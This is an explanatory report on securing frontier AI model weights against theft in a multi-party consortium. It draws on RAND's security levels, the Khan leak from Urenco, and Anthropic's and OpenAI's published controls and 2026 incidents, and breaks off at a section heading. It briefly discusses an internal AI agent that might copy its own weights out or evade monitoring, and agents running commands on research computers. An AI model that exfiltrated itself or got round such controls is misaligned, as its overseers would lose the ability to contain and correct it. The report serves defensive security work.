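# Protecting model weights and deployment pipelines against theft in a multi-party AI consortium

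## What has to be protected, and from whom

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, specialised chips run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights step by step to improve its predictions. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without its developer. Weight security means keeping the file away from people who have no right to it. It also covers the deployment pipeline, which is the storage, software, chips and networks that carry weights from training to the servers that answer users.

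A single company owns each of today's leading closed models, whose weights are unpublished. If several states, companies or laboratories formed a consortium to build a frontier model (one that matches or beats the most capable models of its time), they would have to protect its weights from each other as well as from outsiders. There seems to be no public example yet of a consortium that has trained such a model and kept its weights closed. The evidence on how to do it comes from single developers, pairs of institutions, other technologies such as uranium enrichment, and proposed designs.

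### One file, most of the value

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which was written for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and is usually called "the RAND report". It argues for concentrating on weights because they contain the results of everything expensive about training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, on top of the data and the unpublished techniques. A thief avoids these expenses but still needs chips to run the model and its architecture (the structure into which the weights fit, which the weights file itself may reveal). The report put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a piece of a word. At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

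The owner of a model cannot take back a stolen copy of its weights. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the thief can easily make more copies. The developer also cannot enforce its restrictions on a stolen copy. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working on the highest level of protection, pointed out in her 2025 talk *Security* that a thief can strip out the safety training the developer added before release. RAND counts one past leak of a then-leading model as certain and a second as arguable, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

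Size is the only property of the weight file that helps the defender, since frontier weights take up terabytes. Copying out a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second link and about six months over a one-megabit-per-second link. An outbound bandwidth cap, which limits how much data can leave a system in a given time, is meant to slow theft in this way. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought a cap could work with little harm to legitimate use, while others expected it to fail and to cripple the service as well.

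### The path through the pipeline

In the training cluster, the weights sit unencrypted in chip memory because an ordinary chip has to read a number before it can multiply by it. The training software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can resume after a crash. A long run produces many checkpoints, and the late ones are nearly as good as the final model. The developer can encrypt them on disk, but the training job has to decrypt them to resume. The cluster therefore needs access to the key, and an intruder who controls the job can probably use it too.

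Copies of the weights spread from storage to other systems. Researchers load them to train the model further on narrower tasks, and evaluators load them to test for dangerous abilities. Every group of machines that answers users holds a full, decrypted working copy for as long as it runs, and these groups are often in several buildings. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read what another on the same machine had left in the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most models. RAND notes that the leftover data might include weights.

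Backups and forgotten copies are mundane, but they may be the most dangerous part of the pipeline. A researcher may make a temporary copy and never delete it, or old checkpoints may stay on a disk that nobody monitors. RAND cites Uber, where attackers reached user data through database backups in a less secure environment. According to Thiergart, weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own machines and laptops as late as May 2025.

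Developers can routinely encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but encrypting them during use remains a gap. The main candidate for closing it is confidential computing, which runs a program in a hardware-protected area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the strategic next step, but in mid-2024 RAND still judged the technology "nascent and not production-ready" for this purpose.

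### RAND's attackers and security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They used the interviews and the literature to build a scale of attackers, the operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5), and a matching scale of defences, the security levels (SL1 to SL5).

| Class | Size of the operation | Typical attacker | Level meant to stop it |
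|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with less money and skill but real access | Crime syndicate, industrial spy, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
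| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their few top priorities | SL5 |

Assurance is weaker at the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

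RAND's report then lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Most of these vectors predate AI, as do most of the cases below, which come from its appendix.

| Category (number of vectors) | A real case |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Intruders reached the password manager LastPass through media software on an employee's own computer; a fix had existed for more than two years |
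| Compromising credentials (4) | A hacker got into Uber in 2022 by tricking staff with targeted messages |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | The SolarWinds attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud |
| Bypassing the security system altogether (3) | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with too many permissions |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Researchers extracted one layer of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access |
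| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Over 15 years, 17 families of malware used USB devices to reach computers cut off from any network |
| Physical access (7) | Thieves posing as night cleaners put devices that record keystrokes on a bank's computers in London |
| Supply chain (3) | Attackers entered the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence (5) | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

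One of the AI-specific vectors is distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, which copies abilities without copying weights.

The experts also scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). They assumed an average technology company with SL1 defences and counted anything that brought the thief closer to the weights as a success. Social engineering (tricking staff) scores 3 for amateurs and reaches 5 at OC3. Less secure extra copies score 5 for both classes of state attacker. Nine vectors score 1 for all attackers below state level and higher for states, including armed break-ins, planting job candidates, and what RAND calls organisational leverage, where the attacker gains a hold over the institution, for example by investing in it. (The count is eight in the report's text and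 about a dozen in its summary.) The scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions, which diverged most on what states can do.

The levels are cumulative. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers and sent only through encrypted channels. SL3 adds central storage, software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them easily, and approval by more than one person for sensitive actions (called dual authorisation when two people are required). Its defences must also account for an attacker who may already work at the organisation. At SL4, the defender no longer trusts software at the critical points, so hardware limits the rate of output and confidential computing protects the weights in use. SL5 keeps all weights that are not in production on a network with no outside connection. The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4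 and eight at SL5. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024, and the SL5 Task Force has since drafted a standard for it.

RAND's eight urgent recommendations are mostly the contents of SL3, and most of them would take a well-motivated company about a year:

- write a security plan around the theft of weights;
- gather all copies on a few monitored systems;
- reduce the number of people with access;
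- harden the interfaces through which people use the weights;
- run an insider-threat programme;
- build defences in layers;
- hire outside teams to attack the system as a real adversary would;
- adopt confidential computing, the hardest of the eight.

Three further projects might take around five years: physical limits on bandwidth, special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, and fully isolated networks for training and research.

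The experts disagree about how much of this is enough against a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some experts also insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to "the low tens", while others found such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

### Where the leading developers stand

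*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay in the newsletter Attack Surface AI from the months after April 2026, gives the most recent estimate. It rates the frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and adds that Anthropic has some SL4-type measures, such as letting only approved programs run. In May 2025, Thiergart had estimated that most of the laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some far lower. Both estimates are personal judgements that cite no outside audit, but together they are consistent with slow progress.

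Many AI developers say they intend to improve their security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers and lists weight security among their common components. However, *Implications of the AI Security Gap* estimates that the companies are at least several years away from even a pared-down version of SL5, the highest level on the scale.

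If SL3 is about right, a leading developer could probably hold off a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, but probably not a competent intelligence agency that made a serious attempt. This is a problem for a consortium of states because many plausible members run such agencies and could defeat its defences from the first day.

### What several members change

RAND's levels describe one organisation that owns the model, employs the staff and decides what happens in the building. RAND also considers "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model independently, but it assigns the measures to the developer. In a consortium, these roles are divided among several parties.

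Suppose each member institution keeps a copy of the weights, and each site has the same independent chance *p* of having its copy stolen in a given year. The chance of a theft from at least one of *n* sites is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, the risk is 5 per cent with one site and about 23 per cent with five. The 5 per cent is invented, and real sites would not be independent, because they would run much of the same software and a single flaw could expose all of them. Their security would also vary. A thief who can choose will choose the weakest site, and strong protection at the other four does not protect the copy held there.

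A consortium also increases the number of staff with access to the weights, because each member will want its own people close to them, partly to learn and partly to watch the others. If the limit is thirty people, five members get six each. Vetting them is harder than in a single company. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for an AI industry that employs many foreign nationals. A consortium would have foreign nationals by design, and each government might trust only its own checks.

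Every member also brings suppliers, some of which answer to a state. The clearest precedent in RAND's appendix is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned. For decades, the two agencies could read the classified messages of dozens of countries that had bought the machines in good faith. A consortium that lets one member choose the chips, the locks or the encryption software takes a similar risk.

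The threat also depends on the country where a site is located. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that tries to steal weights quietly, but RAND warns that organisations will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have a record of operating against targets on their own soil. Ordinary law can give such a state further power. China, for instance, requires people who find new software flaws to report them to the state before they tell the software's maker, so a site under such a law has an attacker with early knowledge of its weak points.

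Some of RAND's advice hardly makes sense for a consortium. At SL4, RAND advises the organisation to vet its investors and others in positions of influence, but in a consortium the investors are the members. The experts considered planting a job candidate infeasible for anyone but a state, yet a member can openly place a scientist on the staff through a secondment. A member can also exert organisational leverage through a seat on the board. A member may be both a full partner and a suspect, and the rules have to treat it as both without driving it out.

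The host, which operates the building and machines where the weights are stored, may own only a share of the model or none of it. Disk encryption does little against a host that can read the memory of running chips. Confidential computing addresses this problem directly, but the host also has uninterrupted physical access to the machines and can use any tools it chooses. RAND's experts gave an OC5 attacker a 40 to 60 per cent chance of breaking physical hardware protections, and an OC4 attacker a 20 to 40 per cent chance.

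### Four kinds of thief

It helps to ask of any safeguard which thief it would stop, because the answers differ a great deal.

An outsider has to get in, find the weights and transfer terabytes out without setting off an alarm. Nearly all the measures in SL1 to SL3 make that harder. Keeping fewer copies leaves fewer places to attack, prompt software updates fix known vulnerabilities, and a bandwidth cap slows the transfer, giving defenders more time to detect it.

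An individual insider already has a valid login and a reason to be there. Most of the interviewed experts saw insiders as a significant source of risk. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Dual authorisation works well against this threat because it forces the insider to find an accomplice. Bribery and extortion can also lead an honest employee to steal, and RAND stresses that the recruiter can pose as anyone. In a consortium, an outside agency could recruit an engineer while pretending to act for one of the members, and the partners would blame each other when the theft was discovered.

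A member state doesn't need stealth, because it can give lawful orders to its own citizens on the staff, compel suppliers, or take over a site on its territory. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint the employees who resisted. RAND's experts gave even an OC5 attacker only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of a successful military takeover, but they were mostly thinking of foreign forces, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk of a government seizing a building in its own capital. Dual authorisation fails if both approvers answer to the same government, so the approvers have to come from different members, or the key has to exist only in parts that several members hold. Even then, a state willing to wreck the partnership can take the hardware, and protection depends on whether the seized machines contain readable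 weights.

The fourth thief is an AI agent working inside the system, either the protected model itself or another model that writes code and runs experiments there. Thiergart's *Closing the AI Security Gap* is most concerned with models that companies use only internally. Some of these lack safety guardrails, some have access to the training and deployment machinery, and one of them might try to copy itself out. The paper proposes treating such systems as a new type of insider, possibly with a degree of autonomy that existing insider programmes have never dealt with. It argues that strong containment can delay a far more capable AI but cannot hold it indefinitely. A bandwidth cap works on an agent as it does on a person, but dual authorisation helps only if the second approver is not another copy of the same model. A consortium would also have to work out whose instructions the agent was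 following, if anyone's.

### Why methods leak more easily than weights

Members can also steal the knowledge of how to train the model. RAND's companion report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), draws on a workshop with twenty experts and extends the earlier framework to the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. These techniques matter because better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

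A technique may be small enough to fit in a few lines of code or a remark at a party, so its size does not protect it. It also exists in documents, chat messages and people's heads at the same time. Weights can stay on guarded servers, but people have to know a method to work on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for insights, including some that don't apply to weights, such as former employees and skilful questioning in conversation. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only one part. At the highest level, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, which severely restricts researchers whose work consists of combining ideas.

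Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method is useful only once someone with enough chips, data and engineers applies it. The method then improves every later model they build. Consortium members are likely to have those resources, and their researchers will learn the methods by doing the work, regardless of who controls access to the weights.

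## Urenco: centrifuge designs stolen from a three-country consortium

In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to pool their work on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. They set up a joint company, Urenco, which still sells enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall, and a cascade of many linked machines raises the share of uranium-235 step by step. Because a cascade can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, the design was valuable to any state that wanted a nuclear weapon. Within six years of the agreement, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, had left for Pakistan with knowledge of Urenco's machines.

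### The security rules of 1970

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo, named after the Dutch town where Urenco has its plant, on 4 March 1970. The text, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), puts a Joint Committee in charge of the collaboration. Each government has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee rules on questions of secrecy and on any transfer of information, licences or equipment outside the three countries. An annex sets the security rules:

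- Each state protects shared secrets as strictly as its own secrets of the same grade, and never below an agreed minimum.
- A table matches the four national grades of secrecy, and a state that receives a document may not lower its grade without the sender's consent.
- An agency in each state applies the rules on its own territory, and the Joint Committee can demand reports from it.
- A visitor to a restricted site in another member state needs clearance at home and a written accreditation, sent ahead, that gives its scope, its duration and the highest grade allowed.
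- A state must report a loss or suspected leak "without delay", but only the state where it happened may investigate and prosecute.

The consortium therefore had common classification and clearance rules before Khan arrived, and they were strictest for people who crossed a border. A British engineer needed approval from two governments to visit the Almelo plant, while someone hired by a Dutch firm in Amsterdam went through only Dutch checks.

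Another rule should have covered Khan. Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, told the British Parliament in December 1979 that citizens of countries outside the consortium could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement, and that nobody had sought this agreement for Khan (Hansard, 1979). The published annex does not contain the rule, so it was presumably part of the agreed minimum standards. The rule relied on the member state to request agreement, because the committee had no list of its own of who worked where.

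### What Khan was cleared for and what he saw

Khan, a Pakistani citizen with a degree from Delft, joined the engineering laboratory FDO in May 1972. FDO belonged to the Dutch industrial group VMF-Stork and worked under contract for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in the project. According to a Dutch parliamentary committee's report, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), the Ministry of Economic Affairs had rated his post as low in confidentiality, so the BVD, the domestic security service, ran a simple administrative check. It found nothing against him. Officially, he studied metals and did not handle vital data.

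His actual work went well beyond this. In the autumn of 1974 he spent two weeks translating documents inside the Almelo plant. The Dutch radio programme Argos later obtained a secret government inquiry report from July 1979 and quoted it in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (VPRO Argos, 2005). The investigators concluded that Khan had been in a position to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. When FDO needed manufacturing reports in English, he offered his wife as a translator and took the reports home. These reports were classified at the two lowest of the treaty's four grades. A handwritten list of his assignments also includes work on the 4M, the most advanced centrifuge of the time. He studied metals, the drive and the welds in the cascade pipes for it, and from 1975 he also had reports to translate.

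The investigators wrote only that Khan could have seen the 4M drawings, but VPRO Argos treats the appendices as proof that he obtained the technology. The appendices prove that he worked on the machine, but not that he had its complete design. The more useful finding for the consortium is that his clearance stayed the same while his work changed. The ministry had graded his job description in 1972, and apparently nobody graded it again when he moved from metals research to translating manufacturing reports.

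Responsibility for his access was spread over at least five bodies:

| Body | Its duty | What happened with Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee | Approve access for citizens of other countries; receive reports of leaks | Nobody asked it about Khan, and it heard of the suspected leak years late |
| Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs | Secure the project in the Netherlands; grade each post | It graded his post low, and one of its security officers had him moved off centrifuge work in 1975 |
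| BVD | Vet staff to the level the grade required | It ran a paper check in 1972 and a second inquiry in 1975, which found no proof that he had vital data |
| FDO and its parent company | Supervise him day to day | FDO let him take graded reports home, and managers heard a colleague's warnings |
| British and West German governments | Apply the rules on their own territory | They had no power to investigate in the Netherlands |

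When the parliamentary committee asked who had been responsible, the interior minister said that Economic Affairs handled the project's security and that the BVD was responsible only for the quality of the vetting. Members replied that they could not find such a sharp division in the decree governing the services. They also objected that the government had assigned civil servants to investigate other civil servants' mistakes, and would have preferred independent outsiders.

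### Warnings that stayed in the Netherlands

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, suspected Khan early on. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) reconstructs his warnings. In 1975 he twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously to report a foreign colleague, though the ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he told his supervisor he was surprised that a foreigner handled information for which Veerman himself had needed a security check. He put it cautiously because the supervisor was on good terms with Khan.

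In September 1976, about nine months after Khan left, Veerman gave the company's directors a detailed account with a BVD officer present. He told them that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and that he had been offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once. In mid-1977 he showed FDO's management a letter from Khan asking him for photographs of secret material. Veerman later told the BVD that a director had suggested burning it. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him. The national ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal had no direct link with what Veerman told the BVD, but the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later judged it plausible that it was connected with his reports.

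Veerman's accounts vary on some points, including how clearly he spoke up while Khan was still at FDO. But the authorities already had their own suspicions by then. In a 2006 debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, justice minister Piet Hein Donner confirmed that an Economic Affairs security officer had Khan removed from centrifuge work in 1975. Donner maintained that the evidence at that stage did not justify a prosecution. That may be right, but the treaty's threshold for telling the partners was much lower, requiring only reasonable suspicion of a leak.

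The British government asked for a full report in April 1979, after allegations in the press. That December Lamont told Parliament that Britain still had no satisfactory explanation for the silence. Tam Dalyell, the member who had called the debate, guessed that Dutch officials had been too embarrassed to speak. He also argued that the delay had done harm, because a British government that knew about Khan would have understood sooner why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, electrical devices that can drive centrifuge motors. Britain began to control exports of these inverters in November 1978, before the Joint Committee had heard anything official about Khan. Dalyell's argument is plausible, but nobody can say how many purchases an earlier warning would have stopped.

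### What Pakistan gained

In early 1980, the Dutch government sent parliament a public version of the inquiry that left out the 4M. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, a page from an archive on Dutch nuclear power, quotes its conclusions. The investigators had not conclusively established that Khan deliberately took secrets or passed them on, but they found it plausible that Pakistan had gained sensitive knowledge through him and had saved considerable time in building a pilot enrichment plant.

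How much Khan took on paper is still disputed. Dutch economics minister Laurens Jan Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, but had taken contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge about them. Later evidence suggests that detailed designs did leak. Iran admitted receiving centrifuge drawings and parts from middlemen, some of them Pakistani, and diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that equipment in Libya was clearly based on designs from Urenco's Dutch and German branches. Khan may not have taken all of these designs from FDO himself.

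Knowledge of the suppliers was valuable in its own right, because Pakistan could use it to find firms able to make parts its own industry could not. According to a US embassy cable published by the National Security Archive, the Dutch company Van Doorne Transmissie had sold steel tubes to Pakistan. Its representative called the tubes very common and insisted that the firm had acted openly until it noticed it needed an export licence. A frontier AI developer's list of chip, cooling and data suppliers would be less useful to a thief, because most of these firms are already well known.

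An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence in November 1983, but an appeal court annulled the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address. Prosecutors closed the case in 1986, reasoning that Pakistan would not extradite him. The criminal file has since disappeared, probably through routine destruction, and only the judgment and the record of the hearing survive. Under the treaty, the other two members could give information to the Dutch authorities but could not bring a case over a leak on Dutch soil.

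### What the consortium changed

In June 1979 the Joint Committee asked Urenco to review security at all three industrial partners. In September the committee concluded that the existing rules were adequate in principle but poorly applied. It therefore tightened monitoring and required the national security authorities to send it regular reports. The consortium's own security working group objected to the way the review had begun, according to a German official's letter of December 1979 that *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) summarises from British archives. The group thought the committee should never have asked the company how the partner countries handled classification, because that was the group's job and the treaty already allowed the committee to demand reports from the national agencies.

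Britain reviewed its own sites and assured the others that it fully followed the rules. Because each government essentially inspected itself, the case shows a serious lapse in one member state but not how the three compared. Brinkhorst told the Dutch parliament in 2006 that Urenco's security had since improved greatly. He also said that centrifuge technology had not counted as a proliferation threat until the early 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that addressed that danger in March 1970.

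The larger change came when the partners let other countries use the machines. France joined them in the Treaty of Cardiff, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007) reproduces and which took effect in July 2006. It allowed the French company Areva, now Orano, to enrich uranium with Urenco's process. Urenco also runs a plant in New Mexico under a separate agreement with the United States. Both countries host the centrifuges on "black box" terms, meaning that the plant gets the use of the machines without the knowledge of how to build them. In outline, the supply works like this:

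1. A separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company, keeps the design and makes the centrifuges. Urenco and Orano each own half of it, but Orano's share does not entitle it to the design.
2. The firm makes the sensitive parts at its own works in Europe and ships them to the plant.
3. Its own staff assemble the centrifuges there in a controlled building, close the casings and install the machines in cascades.
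4. The operator takes over the finished cascades. Its staff supply gas and electricity, watch pressures and temperatures, and collect the enriched uranium.
5. The machines run for years without maintenance inside the casing. If one fails, the operator can shut it off and leave it in place, so its engineers have no routine reason to open it.

The host country's regulators still need some technical information to license the plant. International inspectors also need access, because a closed casing hides the design but does not stop an operator from rearranging the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium. In the early 1980s the centrifuge states and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls, which let inspectors check how the machines were used while revealing little about how they were built.

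### Centrifuges and model weights

The stolen centrifuge designs were instructions, so Pakistan still had to find special steel, machine the parts, balance the rotors and make whole cascades run. It was still building up its enrichment project when the project became public in 1979. The years this work took gave other governments a chance to block exports, even if they used it late. A thief who already has chips could use stolen weights without that delay, so prompt reporting between members would mostly protect the remaining copies and the next model. An AI consortium would therefore have to rely much more on prevention than Urenco did.

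Model weights are easier to protect than centrifuge designs in one respect, because their owner can encrypt them and could release the key only to approved hardware. The host would then have something like a sealed centrifuge. Khan learned by reading reports and testing metals, and as Brinkhorst remarked in the Dutch House of Representatives, knowledge stored in brains is much harder to control than goods. Training methods are closer to what Khan took, since they too end up in people's heads.

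The Khan case is a good reason to check subcontractors as closely as the main sites, and to review a person's clearance whenever their work changes. It also supports letting members use a model without giving them the weights. The black-box arrangements with France and the United States are weaker evidence for this approach than they seem, because both countries already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment industries, and so had no pressing reason to cut a centrifuge open. Members of an AI consortium might badly want the weights.

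## Security at Anthropic and OpenAI: published controls and the breaches of 2026

A consortium formed today would probably copy its security from whichever member already guarded a frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, have each published some of their security controls. Both also had security incidents in 2026: a security start-up got into Anthropic's business systems, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device, and a few of OpenAI's AI agents ran commands on the company's research computers. Nobody has reported stolen weights in any of the three cases, but this offers limited reassurance because nothing in the public accounts suggests that any of the intruders tried to take them.

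### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's scaling policy, as in force in May 2025, set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches each one, grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels. The company first applied ASL-3, the third level, on 22 May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with modest scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Filters on the model's answers are supposed to prevent this, but a thief with the weights can run the model without the filters, so ASL-3 also includes security measures to protect the weights.

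In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls. They cover an attack from initial entry, through movement between systems, to extraction of the weights. Anthropic also released a longer report and highlighted four controls: endpoint software control, dual authorisation, change management and limits on outbound traffic.

Anthropic uses binary allowlisting for endpoint software control. Each company machine checks programs against an approved list and refuses to start anything else. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the malware doesn't run and the employee sees an error message. Allowlisting gives much less protection against an intruder who misuses an approved program, such as a web browser or a scripting tool.

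Dual authorisation governs access to the weights, and change management applies the same principle to the system's code and settings. Without change management, an engineer who could quietly edit the access rules could get to the weights without anyone's approval.

Anthropic described its limits on outbound traffic as preliminary and more specific to protecting weights than its other controls, which security-conscious organisations already use. The security systems can detect and block the surge in traffic that copying a model causes. The company hopes eventually to lower the limit so far that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected. The announcement gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

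### The attackers outside its scope

ASL-3 is meant to protect the weights from criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic left out state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance with a new chain of software flaws, and roughly ten non-state groups with similar resources. It reasoned that the model should not add much to the harm these attackers could already do.

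Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the standard further. The revised policy covers "basic" insider risk, the risk from staff with no access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has such access or can request it for a limited time, regardless of skill. The size of this gap depends on how many people can request access.

Anthropic would still treat a theft by one of its engineers as a security incident, and dual authorisation is meant to prevent such a theft, but the company does not promise that its defences would stop one. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an insider with real access, so ASL-3 requires less than SL3 on this point, although the two share many measures.

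These exclusions are a problem for a consortium. A member state that wanted its own copy of the weights would be a state programme with a specific target, and the scientists it seconded would be insiders who could request access, so ASL-3 covers neither.

### Changes in 2026

Anthropic replaced its scaling policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. It argued that a single company may be unable to implement the strongest safeguards, citing SL5, which RAND expected to require help from national security agencies. The company also promised regular risk reports and a roadmap that includes research into unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers. If Anthropic is right about SL5, a consortium that included governments would have an advantage over any company, though the agencies helping it could also be a threat.

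In October 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on models acting against their developer's wishes, with access to some evidence that Anthropic withholds from the public. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from such behaviour had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. After seeing the withheld examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That concern applies more to an AI agent inside the network than to an outside thief, who would also have to get past the access controls.

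### OpenAI's published measures

OpenAI gave a fairly full technical description of its controls in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024). Several people have to approve access to the storage that holds research weights. That storage connects to the research environment over private links, which reduces its exposure to the internet. Traffic from the environment can go only to a short list of approved internet addresses. OpenAI also runs detection systems but keeps their details secret.

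Anthropic's cap limits how fast data can leave, but a patient thief might get around it by sending a little at a time. OpenAI's list limits where data can go, though it might not stop a thief who has an account at an approved storage service. The two methods work well together, so a consortium would have no reason to use only one.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its physical security and its handling of secrets. Staff had to scan their fingerprints to enter certain rooms, and the company restricted sensitive projects to small groups whose members could discuss the work only with each other. Prosecutors allege that an engineer still got into a restricted conference room in 2026.

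### Cathedral's route through business software

Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral a few months before it tested Anthropic's security. The test was part of an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic said the researchers spent several days trying to breach Anthropic's own software and failed, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). They then turned to commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies use for tasks such as administration and sales. Cathedral's AI agents found a way through it in less than 12 hours, apparently not counting the days spent on the failed attempt.

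According to a draft of Cathedral's report, described in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details and basic account records. It said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

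Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers had fixed it, informed federal officials and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. These details come from 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting.

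A same-day response could be fast enough to protect weights, though it comes too late to stop an intruder from reading salaries and messages. Over a link capped at one megabit per second, a thief could move about 11 gigabytes in a day, or roughly half a per cent of a two-terabyte model. This protection assumes that the weights sit behind such a cap and that the monitoring flags the relevant part of the intrusion. Anthropic said it flagged "some" of the activity, which leaves unclear how much it missed.

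Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the test proved. Cathedral described a severe gap between new attack methods and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security and broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its data access to a minimum, as good research practice requires. Both companies had a commercial interest in how the test was understood, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust its systems.

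Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request and concluded that the researchers had found a major problem. He thought that connections to outside software cause trouble for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view is probably the best guide to the dispute, although he too relied on a draft by one of the parties.

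The intrusion tested the ASL-3 controls on weights little, if at all. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the separation between Anthropic's human resources software and its model servers withstood an attack or was never attacked. Business systems can still be useful to someone planning a later theft. Internal messages may show who approves access to the weights, and transcripts may contain training methods that are valuable in themselves. OpenAI had a comparable problem in an earlier ethical hack, which Yildirim says exposed several of its employees' ChatGPT accounts.

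### The recording device at OpenAI

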